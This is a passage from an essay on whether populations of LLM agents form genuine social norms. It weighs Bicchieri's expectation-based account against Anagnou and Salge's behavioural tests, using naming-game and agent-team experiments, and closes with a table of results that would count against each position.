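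Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. In a small group, chance early matches can let the less favoured word win, but in a larger group they average out. The majority's influence also doesn't seem to weaken with size. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), it stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

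Groups above the threshold fail the third test, so Anagnou and Salge no longer count their shared word as a norm. This is odd, because each agent still follows the same probabilities as an agent in a small group and has the same reason to match its partner. The third test would also exclude any rule that every human society arrived at independently, however strictly people enforced it. The test seems better suited to measuring how arbitrary a norm is than to deciding whether one exists.

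### What expectations explain

A defender of Bicchieri can reply that a definition without expectations doesn't explain why a regularity would survive or collapse when beliefs change. Two groups of agents might both divide spare computing hours equally, criticise any agent that doesn't, and pass all three tests. Agents in the first group share only as long as they believe most others do. Agents in the second share because they believe the others think they should, whatever the others do. News that most agents have secretly stopped sharing would end the practice in the first group but not in the second, so an engineer responsible for the agents would need to know which group they were in.

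The Saudi experiment illustrates the same point with real people. The researchers changed what the men did by correcting their beliefs about one another, without changing anyone's ability to punish or reward them.

Bicchieri's definition also covers norms that nobody currently follows. The first test can't detect these norms because they produce no regular behavior. If people stopped following a norm only because they wrongly believed that others had stopped, correcting that belief could bring the norm back.

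Anagnou and Salge can answer that their tests are only a first step, and that once researchers have found a norm, they can investigate what sustains it, including expectations. This division of work is sensible, especially with systems whose internal workings are poorly understood. But it leaves open whether the agents hold the expectations that make up a norm, because a group of agents could pass every test without any of them having expectations about the group.

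The naming game may be such a case. Ashery and colleagues describe a convention as an outcome that everyone expects, but models shown the instructions thought they were playing against one partner. They may well have expected that partner to choose a particular letter, which is a limited empirical expectation, but they had no reason to expect anything of 23 other agents they hadn't been told about. The game also didn't involve what anyone *ought* to choose. In Bicchieri's terms, the outcome could at most be a convention, because matching was in every player's interest.

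The programming agents in Vaid's teams read and sometimes criticised one another's work, which is closer to what the fourth premise requires, but their expectations remain unknown. No study covered here shows that agents hold normative expectations about a group whose members can respond to them.

### What would count against each position

Each position makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

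| Position | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Agents hold the expectations that make up a norm | News about other agents changes what an agent does but not what it predicts they will do or object to, or news about an unrelated group has the same effect |
| Models only reproduce reports of belief | An agent learns an invented rule from being excluded, ignores harmless habits, and correctly predicts which newcomers will be excluded next |
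| Norms depend on expectations (Bicchieri) | Agents keep enforcing and following a rule, or abandon it, regardless of what they come to believe about one another |
| Norms need no psychological definition (Anagnou and Salge) | Groups that get identical results on all three tests react in opposite ways to the same news, and knowing the agents' expectations would have predicted this |
| People and models act by completing patterns (Leibo and colleagues) | In situations unlike any they know, people choose according to the payoffs, and telling them what someone in their role usually does makes no difference |

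The last test would not be decisive. Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can explain why incentives affect behaviour, so they could say that responding to payoffs is a learned pattern too. Some sceptics would not accept any behaviour as evidence of belief. They disagree with the functional view about what "belief" means, and further experiments on agents won't settle that.
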